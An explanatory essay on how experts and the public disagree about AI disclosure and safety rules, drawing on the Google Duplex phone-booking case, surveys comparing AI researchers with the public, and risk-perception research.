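# When experts and the public disagree about AI disclosure and safety norms

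## What the disagreement is about

People without specialist training in AI often ask for rules that some specialists consider unnecessary or badly aimed. Many want to know whether a voice on the phone, an online account or the writer of a text is a machine. Others want developers to test AI systems longer before release, or to build them more slowly. The two sides tend to disagree about several things at once, so a company or regulator can't decide how much weight such a request deserves just by deferring to specialists or counting how many people support it. A 2018 dispute over a Google product involved most of these disagreements.

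### Google Duplex

On 8 May 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system that phones businesses on a customer's behalf to book a table or ask about opening hours. In *Google Duplex*, Leviathan and Matias (2018) described how the company's engineers had made it sound like a person. The engineers confined it to a few narrow kinds of conversation, trained it on anonymised phone calls, and added "hmm"s and "uh"s, partly to fill pauses while the software was processing. Leviathan and Matias released recordings of calls to real businesses. They called transparency a key part of the service and wanted businesses to understand the intent of each call, but they described no way for the person answering to learn that the caller was software.

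The programmers who watched the Duplex demonstration cheered, according to a Bloomberg story in TechCentral. But the hosts of a San Francisco sports-radio show played a clip and remarked that listeners might soon be unable to tell whether a caller was real, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying". Two days after the demonstration, Google said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in" (Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*).

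The company kept its word. By August, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, test calls opened with the Google Assistant's name and a statement that the call was automated. That November, VentureBeat filmed a call without this notice, but a human operator had made it, and the automated calls were identified as automated. Google added the calling feature to its search engine in 2025, and Thubron's *Hate calling businesses?* notes that each call still begins with an announcement that an automated system is speaking for a user. Google's help page for businesses now lists the service as available in all but five US states, and a business can refuse further calls by saying so on the phone.

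Google met a demand for disclosure within days, and the service is still running eight years later. This is only weak evidence about how much disclosure reduces bookings, because the service could have survived even if it lost one booking in ten.

The critics wanted a disclosure norm, which is a rule or custom that someone must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or its output. A safety norm is a rule or custom that limits, tests or delays an AI system to prevent harm. Duplex needed some of those too. Madeline Lamo, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, pointed out in the NZ Herald that a person with such an assistant could book fifty restaurant tables and resell them. Having the assistant say it is an AI would not prevent that, but a cap might. VentureBeat found that Google allowed one cancellation per restaurant per day and suspended users who cancelled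 too often.

The case for a cap depends on the harm it prevents. Supporters of a disclosure norm can also argue that the receptionist is entitled to know whether the caller is a machine, even if not knowing causes no harm. People often use both defences together. Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a notice partly because machines that pass for people could be useful to fraudsters. It helps to know which defence someone is relying on, because an experiment can undermine a claim about fraud but has little bearing on a claim about entitlement.

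### Which experts, and which public

A lay demand is a rule or practice that people without specialist training in AI ask for. An expert judgment is a conclusion that someone reaches with specialist training or research experience in the matter at issue. The expertise must be in that particular matter because even a phone call to a hair salon raises several.

Part of the disagreement is about how the machine should sound. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested that the law might require bots to have a recognisable voice, and expected this to improve their efficiency if anything. Scott Huffman, an executive on Google's Assistant team, expected people to hang up on an obviously robotic caller. Huffman later said that tests of a plain digital voice had produced many hang-ups and unfinished bookings. On this point the engineers had the relevant expertise and Brynjolfsson was guessing. But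 their evidence is limited, because Google had a stake in the result, Huffman's published remarks contain no figures, and a trial of a robotic voice is weak evidence about a lifelike voice that opens with a notice, which is what Google adopted.

Psychologists and sociologists study whether people who receive such calls will come to distrust the telephone, and engineers have no special knowledge of this. Lawyers know whether a state may compel the notice. Ethicists have worked through the arguments about whether a harmless pretence still wrongs the person it fools, but their conclusions do not have the same kind of authority as a count of how many people hang up.

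For the same reason, the Duplex dispute did not simply set experts against the public. Tufekci, Brundage and Brynjolfsson were all specialists of some sort, as was Tim Wu, a Columbia University law professor who had called in 2017 for "Blade Runner" laws against machines that hide what they are. Google's own staff also differed. The designer Ryan Germick told developers that the team did not want the assistant to pretend to be human. Informed groups have continued to disagree. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a more recent bill that would require bots to identify themselves before an interaction and answer truthfully when anyone asks. The state's association of psychiatrists supported the bill, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy opposed it. A report that "experts" reject a disclosure rule therefore means little unless it specifies which experts object and on which point.

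The term "the public" also needs care, because people's views on disclosure can depend on whether they are reading or writing. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave each of 727 people in the United States a short description of a text that someone had written with AI help. They randomly assigned each participant to take the position of the reader or the writer, then asked whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower for writers than for readers. For example, if 80% of readers said yes, a drop in odds of that size would mean that about 45% of writers did. Because the positions were assigned at random, the gap comes from the position participants took, not from writers being a different sort of person.

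The gap also depends on how the writer used the AI. The 79.7% figure applies when the writer let the AI take the lead. When the writer steered the AI towards a definite plan, readers found disclosure less necessary and writers found it more necessary, and by the study's coefficients the difference between them almost disappears. Participants with higher AI literacy saw less need for disclosure overall. That looks like a small-scale version of the disagreement between specialists and the public, but Fang and colleagues did not design the study to test it and treat the result as exploratory.

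These were written vignettes about AI-assisted texts, and phone calls may work differently. Still, in the Duplex case, the customer who has a machine book a table is in roughly the same position as the writers, and the receptionist who answers is in the same position as the readers. The same person can be in both positions at different times.

### What specialists object to

Specialists mostly dispute particular duties to disclose, and few oppose disclosure itself. In 2018, for example, two weeks after Google demonstrated Duplex, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed a California bill that would have required every "social bot" to declare itself online. EFF welcomed Google's promise of disclosure and said it did not oppose labelling bots "per se", but it thought the bill was too broad. People use bots for poetry, satire and political speech, and a duty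 to label them could spoil the work or expose an anonymous author. The bill also gave platforms 72 hours to decide whether a reported account was a bot, using signals that can wrongly flag people who browse through privacy tools or dictate their messages. EFF was prepared to accept a narrower law, for instance on bots that campaigners deploy in large numbers to sway an election. It wanted legislators to identify the harm that arises *because* the speaker is a bot, and to tailor the duty to that harm.

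A simpler version of the complaint is about machines that nobody mistakes for people. The technologist Lauren Weinstein praised Google's voluntary notice but attacked the bill, which Weinstein expected to put labels on countless systems that were not posing as human, with worse results than Europe's cookie banners. The argument is that people stop reading a warning that appears everywhere. It does not apply to a notice at the start of a Duplex call, because the recordings suggest that the people answering, one of whom called the software "sir", did not know they were talking to a machine.

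Other specialists accept an opening notice but object to repeated reminders during use that the other party is an AI system. The dispute is sharpest over companion chatbots, which companies design for a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a paper in which two researchers argue that compulsory reminders could deepen the distress of isolated users.

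In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose a different trigger for disclosure. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and they want a system to state that it is an AI whenever a user asks directly. It must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it may stay in character when asked "Are you my girlfriend?", which is a question about a role. The rule therefore leaves room for consensual role-play. Because the behaviour is built into the model, a company that builds a product on it cannot simply omit the disclosure, as it could with an on-screen notice. Brynjolfsson called the same rule a "bare minimum" in 2018. Its weakness is that people ask only when they already suspect they are talking to an AI, and the receptionists in Google's recordings apparently did not. Gausen and colleagues propose it as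 an addition to other forms of notice, which seems right.

A further group worries that labels make useful work look worse than it is. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, take the case of an artist who prototypes an image with AI and then paints over it by hand. They argue that an "AI-generated" label hides the artist's part, doesn't show whether content is accurate and, worse, encourages people to trust whatever is unlabelled. They would have creators explain how they used AI instead. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model of a content platform, in which viewers value work less if it has an AI label. When the AI is good, compulsory labelling therefore discourages creators from using it where it would help, and the platform's overall quality falls. In a range of cases, though, disclosure preserves trust with little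 downside. The model takes viewers' lower valuation as given, but how far it counts against labelling depends heavily on whether it reflects a prejudice or a preference. If people simply care who made a work, the label gives them information they want, even if they then value the work less.

Commercial interest can motivate this objection. PC Gamer reported that Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, accepts AI labels at art exhibits and in markets for licensed content but thinks they make "no sense" in game stores, because he expects nearly all games to involve AI soon. Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn't 'Irresponsible' For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* replied that buyers should be able to make informed decisions, and added that Epic was building AI into its own development tools. Epic's commercial interest is real, but it does not refute the objection, because a label that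 every product carries does not help anyone choose between them.

Finally, some specialists think the usual demand asks for too little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experimental study of persuasion, suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI is not enough to make them more watchful. Telling them that the chatbot was trying to persuade them seemed more promising, and reduced its influence without removing it. A regulator who heard only that experts doubt the value of AI notices might conclude that the notice should go, even though the finding points towards a longer one.

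### Evidence and authority

The disagreement involves two questions, and people switch between them without noticing. The epistemic question is whose view is better evidence of what is true, and the legitimacy question is whose view should be binding. A decision is legitimate, as the term is used here, if it gives the people it binds a reason to accept it even when they disagree.

If Huffman was right that a robotic voice loses bookings, the engineers were the better guides on the epistemic question. That would not entitle Google to decide, on the receptionist's behalf, how much pretence is acceptable to complete a booking. Similarly, a legislature can require Google to give a notice, as the European Union and California now do for some AI systems, but passing such a law does not make it true that notices prevent fraud.

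EFF sympathised with people's desire to know whether they are talking to a bot, but said that mistaking a bot for a human is not, on its own, a harm that American free-speech law recognises. One can therefore think the public's wish is reasonable and still deny that it justifies compulsory disclosure. EFF's argument rests on the US Constitution, so it does not automatically apply in other countries.

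Experts can also make claims that fall outside their expertise. Germani and Spitale argue that public trust depends on context and accountability, not on whether a text carries a watermark. They may be right, but this is a claim about the public, and training in ethics doesn't replace asking people what they trust and watching what they do. Lay people are usually the best available source on what they themselves want.

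Being affected by a rule does not by itself confer legitimacy either. Fang and colleagues fairly complain that the people who write disclosure rules are mostly not the ones who live with them. But the readers and writers in their paper were both affected and wanted different things, so someone would still have to choose between them after consulting both.

A developer or regulator facing such a demand should first measure the disagreement, because some gaps come from asking two groups different questions. If the gap is real, the next step is to explain why the groups judge differently, and then to separate mistakes of fact from differences in values. Where facts are in dispute, someone has to weigh how reliable each side has been on similar questions and estimate how the proposed rule would affect the people it covers. They can judge whether the benefits, or people's wish to know on its own,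 justify a duty only after this work. Someone with the standing to do so must then authorise the answer, and that may not be the person who worked it out. The last steps are to write the rule narrowly enough to fit its reason and to review it once there is evidence of how people respond.

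## Measuring whether experts and the public really disagree

To measure how far experts and the public differ, researchers have to ask both groups the same question at about the same time. They have rarely done this for AI, and there seems to be no published survey that does it for disclosure. In the few comparisons of general attitudes, the gap reaches about fifty points on some questions and there is none on others, so a regulator can't use the gap on one question to predict the gap on another.

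### Comparisons of general attitudes

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, is the most careful comparison. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. It defined experts as people living in the US who had published or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and who confirmed that their work related to AI.

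| Share of each group who | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| expect AI to be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 64% | 39% |
| worry a lot about losing human connection | 57% | 37% |
| worry a lot about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
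| worry a lot about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| want more control over AI's use in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| have little or no confidence that US companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

About six in ten adults and 56% of experts also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Broadly, the groups disagree about what AI will bring but have similar doubts about the people in charge of it. The experts are not always more optimistic, since 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

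The two-point difference on control is within the margin of error. Pew's margins are 1.6 points for the public and 3.1 for the experts, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points for the difference between them (the square root of the sum of their squares). The agreement on regulation may not extend to labels, because a person can fear lax regulation and want audits of AI systems while caring little about labels.

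*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey by a University College London (UCL) team, with a rougher comparison to the public. In the summer of 2024, 4,260 AI researchers answered questions, some of them borrowed from surveys of the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. The researchers' figure combines 54% who saw more benefits than risks with 33% who saw roughly equal amounts (Tech Brew, 2025), so their endorsement of AI was much weaker than 87% suggests.

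When UCL asked about specific harms, the public and the researchers picked the same top three from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. In fourth place, the public put worse customer service and the researchers put less social contact. These answers show agreement about how the harms rank, but one group could still be far more worried about all of them.

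The researchers were less concerned than the British public about having AI systems explain their decisions. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that researchers tended to have a "deficit model" of the public, the view that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and will accept it once they know more. They also preferred to involve the public when a technology is being applied rather than when research is being chosen. These findings describe researchers' beliefs about the public, so they don't show that ignorance explains the gap, though someone who already holds the deficit model will be inclined to read it that way.

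O'Donovan and colleagues report that Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them and members of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. Scientists were far more likely than the public to be simply positive (20.6% against 4.4%) and less likely to be sceptical (9.5% against 25.3%). But the largest group of scientists, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, as did 21.2% of the public. Asking only whether benefits outweigh risks doesn't identify this group, because someone who sees a great deal of both will give the same answer as someone who sees little of either, although the first person has much more reason to want rules.

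### What anyone has asked about disclosure

There is plenty of evidence that Americans care about telling AI-made content from human work. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. These results would explain a wish for labels, but Pew asked about being able to tell the difference. Someone could think that was important and hope for better detection software instead, which requires nothing of whoever made the content.

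Other pollsters have asked directly about what should be required. In February 2026, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of 2,509 US adults favoured compulsory labels on publicly distributed deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people or events). In May, 73.7% of respondents in Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) thought political campaigns should always have to disclose AI use in their messages.

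The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 US adults polled by Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and extended to people with the most positive views of AI. This demand goes further than disclosure, and support for it doesn't measure support for disclosure. A hospital could announce its chatbot at the start of every conversation and still violate the right to a human, while a patient might be happy with the chatbot as long as the hospital was open about it.

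None of these pollsters asked whether people should be told when they are talking to a chatbot, or to a machine on the phone. Most people would probably say yes, given how popular related demands are. But this is a guess, and it is no guide to how many would also support repeated reminders.

The evidence on experts is much thinner. UCL asked its researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. The team classed 0.7% of the answers, or about 26, as worries that AI is hard to tell from humans, and 5.4% as worries about the public's misunderstanding of AI.

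The researchers' 0.7% and the public's 76% aren't comparable, and the gap doesn't show that experts hardly care. Pew asked whether something was important, and UCL asked for a single greatest worry, so a researcher who considers disclosure essential but fears unemployment more would not appear in the 0.7%. UCL's coders also had separate categories for misinformation and for fraud, which included deepfakes and voice imitation. When McClain and colleagues asked experts to rate concerns one by one, roughly two-thirds were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. Impersonating someone is different from failing to announce a bot, but the two are close enough to show how much the results depend on the form of the question.

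Neither team asked experts whether disclosure should be required. Some specialists have published objections to particular rules, such as the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee researcher Linnea Laestadius's warning about compulsory chatbot reminders, but these don't show how many specialists agree. So nobody yet knows whether experts and the public disagree about disclosure, or by how much. Claims that they are far apart are probably inferred from the gap in general optimism. That inference is shaky because the two groups nearly agree on the Pew questions closest to disclosure, which are about control and inaccurate information. If they do disagree about disclosure, the published objections suggest that the disagreement is more about particular duties than about the principle.

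### Who answered

The results of an expert survey depend on whom the researchers invited and who replied. Of Pew's experts, 74% were men, 66% worked at universities and 40% were still students. Among these experts, 63% of the men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. If the sample had been half women and these rates had stayed the same, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, which is still more than thirty points above the public's 17%. The shortage of women in the sample therefore doesn't explain the optimism gap, since even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a good outcome.

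The finding about companies is less secure. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, nearly the same as the public's 59%. Only 39% of experts employed by companies felt that way. Whether experts agree with the public therefore depends on where the experts work, and a sample with more company staff would have shown a gap between experts and the public.

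The choice of conferences can matter too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that a different survey of AI researchers had left out the two main conferences on AI and ethics. Mitchell had ignored an invitation to take part, and suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Pew included both conferences, but neither Pew nor UCL sought out the psychologists and lawyers whose expertise is most relevant to disclosure.

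Most of the experts these teams approached never replied. Pew's response rate was 12%. UCL reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in its analysis are about 4% of the 99,516 it invited. Response rates for the public are no better. In Pew's standing panel, 91% of those approached took part, but the rate falls to 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. But Pew knows the age, education and party affiliation of the US population and can weight its public sample to match. No such figures exist for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted.

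Low response rates are a bigger threat to findings of agreement between experts and the public than to findings of a very wide gap. Of the 12% of invited experts who answered, 56% were optimistic about AI's effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. For the true figure among all invited experts to be as low as 17%, only about 12% of those who didn't answer could be optimistic, and it is hard to believe that they were so unlike their colleagues. The apparent agreement on regulation is less secure. If the experts who didn't answer were just ten points less worried about lax rules than those who did, about 47% of all invited experts would be worried, more than ten points below the public's figure. A ten-point difference between those who answered and those who didn't is quite possible.

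### How the question changes the gap

Members of the public are more likely than experts to say they don't know, which can make the two groups seem to disagree when they don't. UCL found that 47% of university researchers wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. In a 2023 poll, 37% of the UK public wanted the same. However, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, both figures are about 49%.

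The same correction leaves the headline gap on risks and benefits mostly intact. When asked about the balance, 15% of the UK public and 4% of researchers chose none of the three answers. Excluding them changes the figures to 67% and 91%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 24. In both cases the calculation assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else, which they may not, so it is best to report the figures with and without them. The Program for Public Consultation asked people to choose between "favor" and "oppose" and recorded 0% as refusing or not knowing on deepfake labels, so some of its 86% probably had no settled view.

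Pollsters can also make opinion look firmer by combining mild answers with strong ones. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. That total combines the 25.2% of Americans who only "somewhat" agreed with the 39.2% who agreed or strongly agreed.

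Differences in date and country are worth checking, but they probably matter less here. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, so comparing an old public survey with a new expert one could misstate a gap by more than ten points. UCL's two surveys were only about a year apart. They covered researchers in 92 countries but only the British public, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Britain or the US. But O'Donovan and colleagues checked the UK-based researchers separately and found no substantial differences on the main issues. A change in the question between years is harder to notice. Before 2026, as Pew Research Center (2026) explains in a footnote, Pew asked about chatbot use only among people who had heard of chatbots, and in different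 words, so the older and newer figures don't form a single trend.

The most serious problem for a regulator is that few of these questions mention any drawback to disclosure, and almost anyone will accept a label that seems to have none. Verasight's question at least offered narrower rules. In that poll, 73.7% wanted campaigns always to disclose AI use, 9.9% wanted disclosure only for images, video or audio, and 8.0% wanted it only for misleading content. A plain yes-or-no question might have put support at about 92%, including the nearly one in five Americans who preferred a narrower rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also wanted a narrower rule from California in 2018.

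Stating a trade-off can also rule out an explanation, such as that people prefer human doctors only because they doubt AI's accuracy. In Pew's 2024 survey, only 26% of US adults thought AI would do better than professionals at medical diagnosis. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 14% wanted a human alone and 81% wanted both. Unless people rejected the premise, they cared about more than accuracy.

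Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted this result as a lack of trust, but the answers don't show whether he is right. A doctor and the software together might catch errors that either would miss alone, and the question didn't mention any added cost or delay from a second reading. The same figures could also be reported as support for human involvement, which 95% wanted, or for AI involvement, which 84% wanted.

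Among the paired comparisons, UCL's question about explanation did present a trade-off between explanation and accuracy. Researchers and the public still differed, which hints that a gap can remain even when both groups see the trade-off, although explaining a decision is different from disclosing that a machine is involved.

Neither Verasight nor Quinnipiac asked the same question with and without a drawback, so their polls can't show how much mentioning one reduces support. A developer or regulator could measure this with a fairly cheap experiment. They could ask a random half of a public sample whether an automated call, like those made by Google Duplex, should begin by saying that it is automated, and ask the other half the same question with the words "even if this meant that one booking in ten failed" added. They would also put both versions to experts, recruiting engineers, psychologists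 and lawyers separately, and give everyone a "don't know" option. The margin of error on the difference between the two versions would be about four points with 1,000 members of the public per version. With 250 experts per version it would be about nine points, so the experiment could detect only a large shift among experts.

If telling both groups about a rule's drawbacks lowers the public's support but hardly changes the experts', the experts probably had those drawbacks in mind already, and much of the original gap came from the two groups picturing different rules. If support changes equally in both groups, or in neither, the gap needs another explanation.

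## Why specialists and the public judge the same risk differently

Specialists and the public can consider the same question and the same drawbacks and still disagree because they count different things as risk. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. In the best-known studies, specialists judged a hazard largely by how many people it kills, while the public also considered who imposes it, whether they can control it and how bad it could get. Researchers still disagree about whether it is a mistake to count these other factors.

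### From death rates to dread

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the public's attitude to risk from accident records. Starr estimated the chance of death and the financial benefit for activities such as flying and using electricity, and plotted one against the other. At similar levels of benefit, the activities people chose were far more dangerous than the ones society imposed. Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

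That ratio is unreliable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, pointed out that Starr's line for involuntary risks rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had an arbitrary position because Starr had given it no benefit. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100. When they fitted new lines to Starr's data, the voluntary and involuntary lines crossed, so no single ratio could describe the distance between them. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect which risks people accept.

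They also noted that accident records don't show what people knew or believed at the time. Similarly, a lack of complaints about automated calls doesn't show that people accept them if they can't tell the calls are automated.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues took a more direct approach in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) and asked people. Their method, the psychometric paradigm, explains perceived risk by people's ratings of a hazard's qualities. Participants put 30 activities and technologies in order of the risk of dying from them. They gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. They then said how much safer, if at all, each one would have to be. Finally, they rated each on nine seven-point scales:

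- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people at risk know the danger
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or familiar
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For instance, people tend to think they can control the hazards they take on voluntarily. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, which replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying ones, and found that two were enough. One is dread, which is high for hazards that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and the other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, slow to cause harm or poorly understood.

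In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared three groups of lay people with 15 professional risk assessors. The correlations in this table show how closely each group's risk scores followed the best available estimates of annual deaths, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Group | Nuclear power's rank among 30 risks | Correlation with annual deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
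| League of Women Voters members | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club members | 8 | 0.56 |
| Risk professionals | 20 | 0.92 |

The League members and students ranked nuclear power first even though they expected it to cause fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. They worried about a disastrous year, in which almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. That estimate leaves out later deaths from cancer, but the difference is so large that many respondents were probably wrong about the facts as well as worried about catastrophe.

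All four groups, including the professionals, rated the nine qualities similarly. The professionals agreed that nuclear power was involuntary and dreaded, but their risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The League members' and students' risk scores, by contrast, could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as "risk".

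Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The order of the risks had hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, and dread and unfamiliarity still explained it. The original participants had wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, but in the new study that link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The new participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average they judged the current risk about acceptable. That average could combine people who want far stricter gun laws with people who want looser ones, and the sample was small. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that people who rate a risk highly are asking for a rule.

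### Feelings, outrage and publicity

According to the affect heuristic, people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their overall good or bad feeling about it, so things they like seem both useful and safe. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) by giving people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that a technology was very beneficial tended to rate it as less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks.

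Risk communication specialist Peter Sandman defines risk as hazard plus outrage. Hazard is the expected harm, and outrage is people's anger at how those responsible have treated them, for instance by hiding information or refusing to share control. Sandman and colleagues (1993) wrote fictional news stories about a chemical spill and varied both the hazard and the outrage. Readers saw more risk when officials were unresponsive and residents were angry. Making the spill more serious or adding technical detail had very little effect. The outrage changed what readers felt and believed but not what they said they would do, so outrage may be a poor guide to behaviour.

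Outrage can also spread beyond the people an event affects. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues described how news media, public agencies and campaign groups strengthen or weaken signals about an event as they pass them on. The resulting alarm can itself cause harm, such as lost sales. When Renn and colleagues (1992) compared 128 hazardous events, they found that the public response correlated more closely with the number of people exposed than with the damage done. The Duplex episode fits this pattern. There was no known injury or fraud, but a great many people heard the recordings, and within two days Google promised disclosure.

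### How AI specialists and the public rate AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, applied the psychometric method to AI. They surveyed 1,100 adults, selected by a panel company to represent the German population, and 119 academic AI specialists, mostly based in Germany. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years, such as AI that "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". For each one, participants judged how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

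| Average rating across the scenarios | Specialists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall verdict | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The team then estimated how people in each group combined risk and benefit into an overall verdict. Among the public, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with a verdict 0.36 points lower, and each extra point of benefit with one 0.70 points higher, so risk had about half the weight of benefit. Among specialists the figures were 0.20 and 0.62, so risk had about a third of the weight. Because there were only 119 specialists, the data are compatible with anything from a seventh to nearly a half. But the difference between the two groups' weights on risk is almost three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

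The public's average verdict on AI was lower mainly because the public saw more risk and less benefit in it. Differences in how the two groups weighed risk and benefit explain little of the gap. The specialists' equation starts from a baseline of −10.1. Putting the public's average ratings into it gives −10.1 − (0.195 × 34.7) + (0.623 × −5.2), or about −20, which is almost exactly the public's own verdict. By this estimate, specialists who saw as much risk and as little benefit in AI as the public does would dislike it just as much.

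Some of those ratings can differ without either side being wrong, because the question was about personal risk. An AI researcher may have less to fear from automation than a clerk does. For the scenario that AI "threatens my professional future", specialists rated the risk at −13 and the public rated it at +15.

There are also signs of the affect heuristic. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among specialists. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, the correlation was about −0.53 in both groups, so specialists also tended to rate riskier scenarios as less useful. But specialists who were generally worried about AI were less likely than worried members of the public to see little benefit in it.

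The individual scenarios show where the groups part:

| Perceived personal risk if AI | Specialists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| flies airplanes by itself | −13 | 37 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 |
| administers justice | 40 | 65 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | −23 | −6 |
| supervises our private life | 65 | 67 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65 | 56 |
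| knows everything about me | 74 | 61 |
| independently writes news | 70 | 50 |

Only about 25 specialists rated each scenario, so any of their figures could easily be off by 20 points. Even so, the public saw much more risk than specialists did when a machine flies a plane or judges a court case, but not when it monitors people or filters what they read. None of the 71 scenarios describes a machine that hides that it is a machine. Such a machine seems closer to covert influence than to flying a plane, which is a reason to doubt that most specialists would find it harmless.

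Even where specialists and the public are said to agree, their ratings can differ widely. The revised paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value*, lists medical diagnosis among the areas where the two groups agree. Both welcomed it, but in the original figures specialists rated it 61 and the public rated it 16.

### An undisclosed machine

The nine scales roughly predict how people will react to a machine that doesn't identify itself. In an automated call like the ones Google demonstrated in 2018, the receptionist didn't choose to talk to a machine, doesn't know that one is calling and can't control what it does. The technology is new, and any loss of trust in phone calls would come later. These features give the call a high score for unfamiliarity. But a mistaken booking wouldn't kill anyone, and few people would feel gut-level dread about one.

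Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people want strict regulation of a risk mainly when they dread it. A booking call from an undisclosed AI should therefore worry them mildly, and a cloned voice asking a grandparent for money should worry them much more. The booking call might still provoke more feeling than its physical danger suggests. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people also tend to dread hazards they can't control, and that involuntariness and lack of control contributed more to dread than they did in 1978. Testing whether this applies to booking calls would require ratings from people who receive them.

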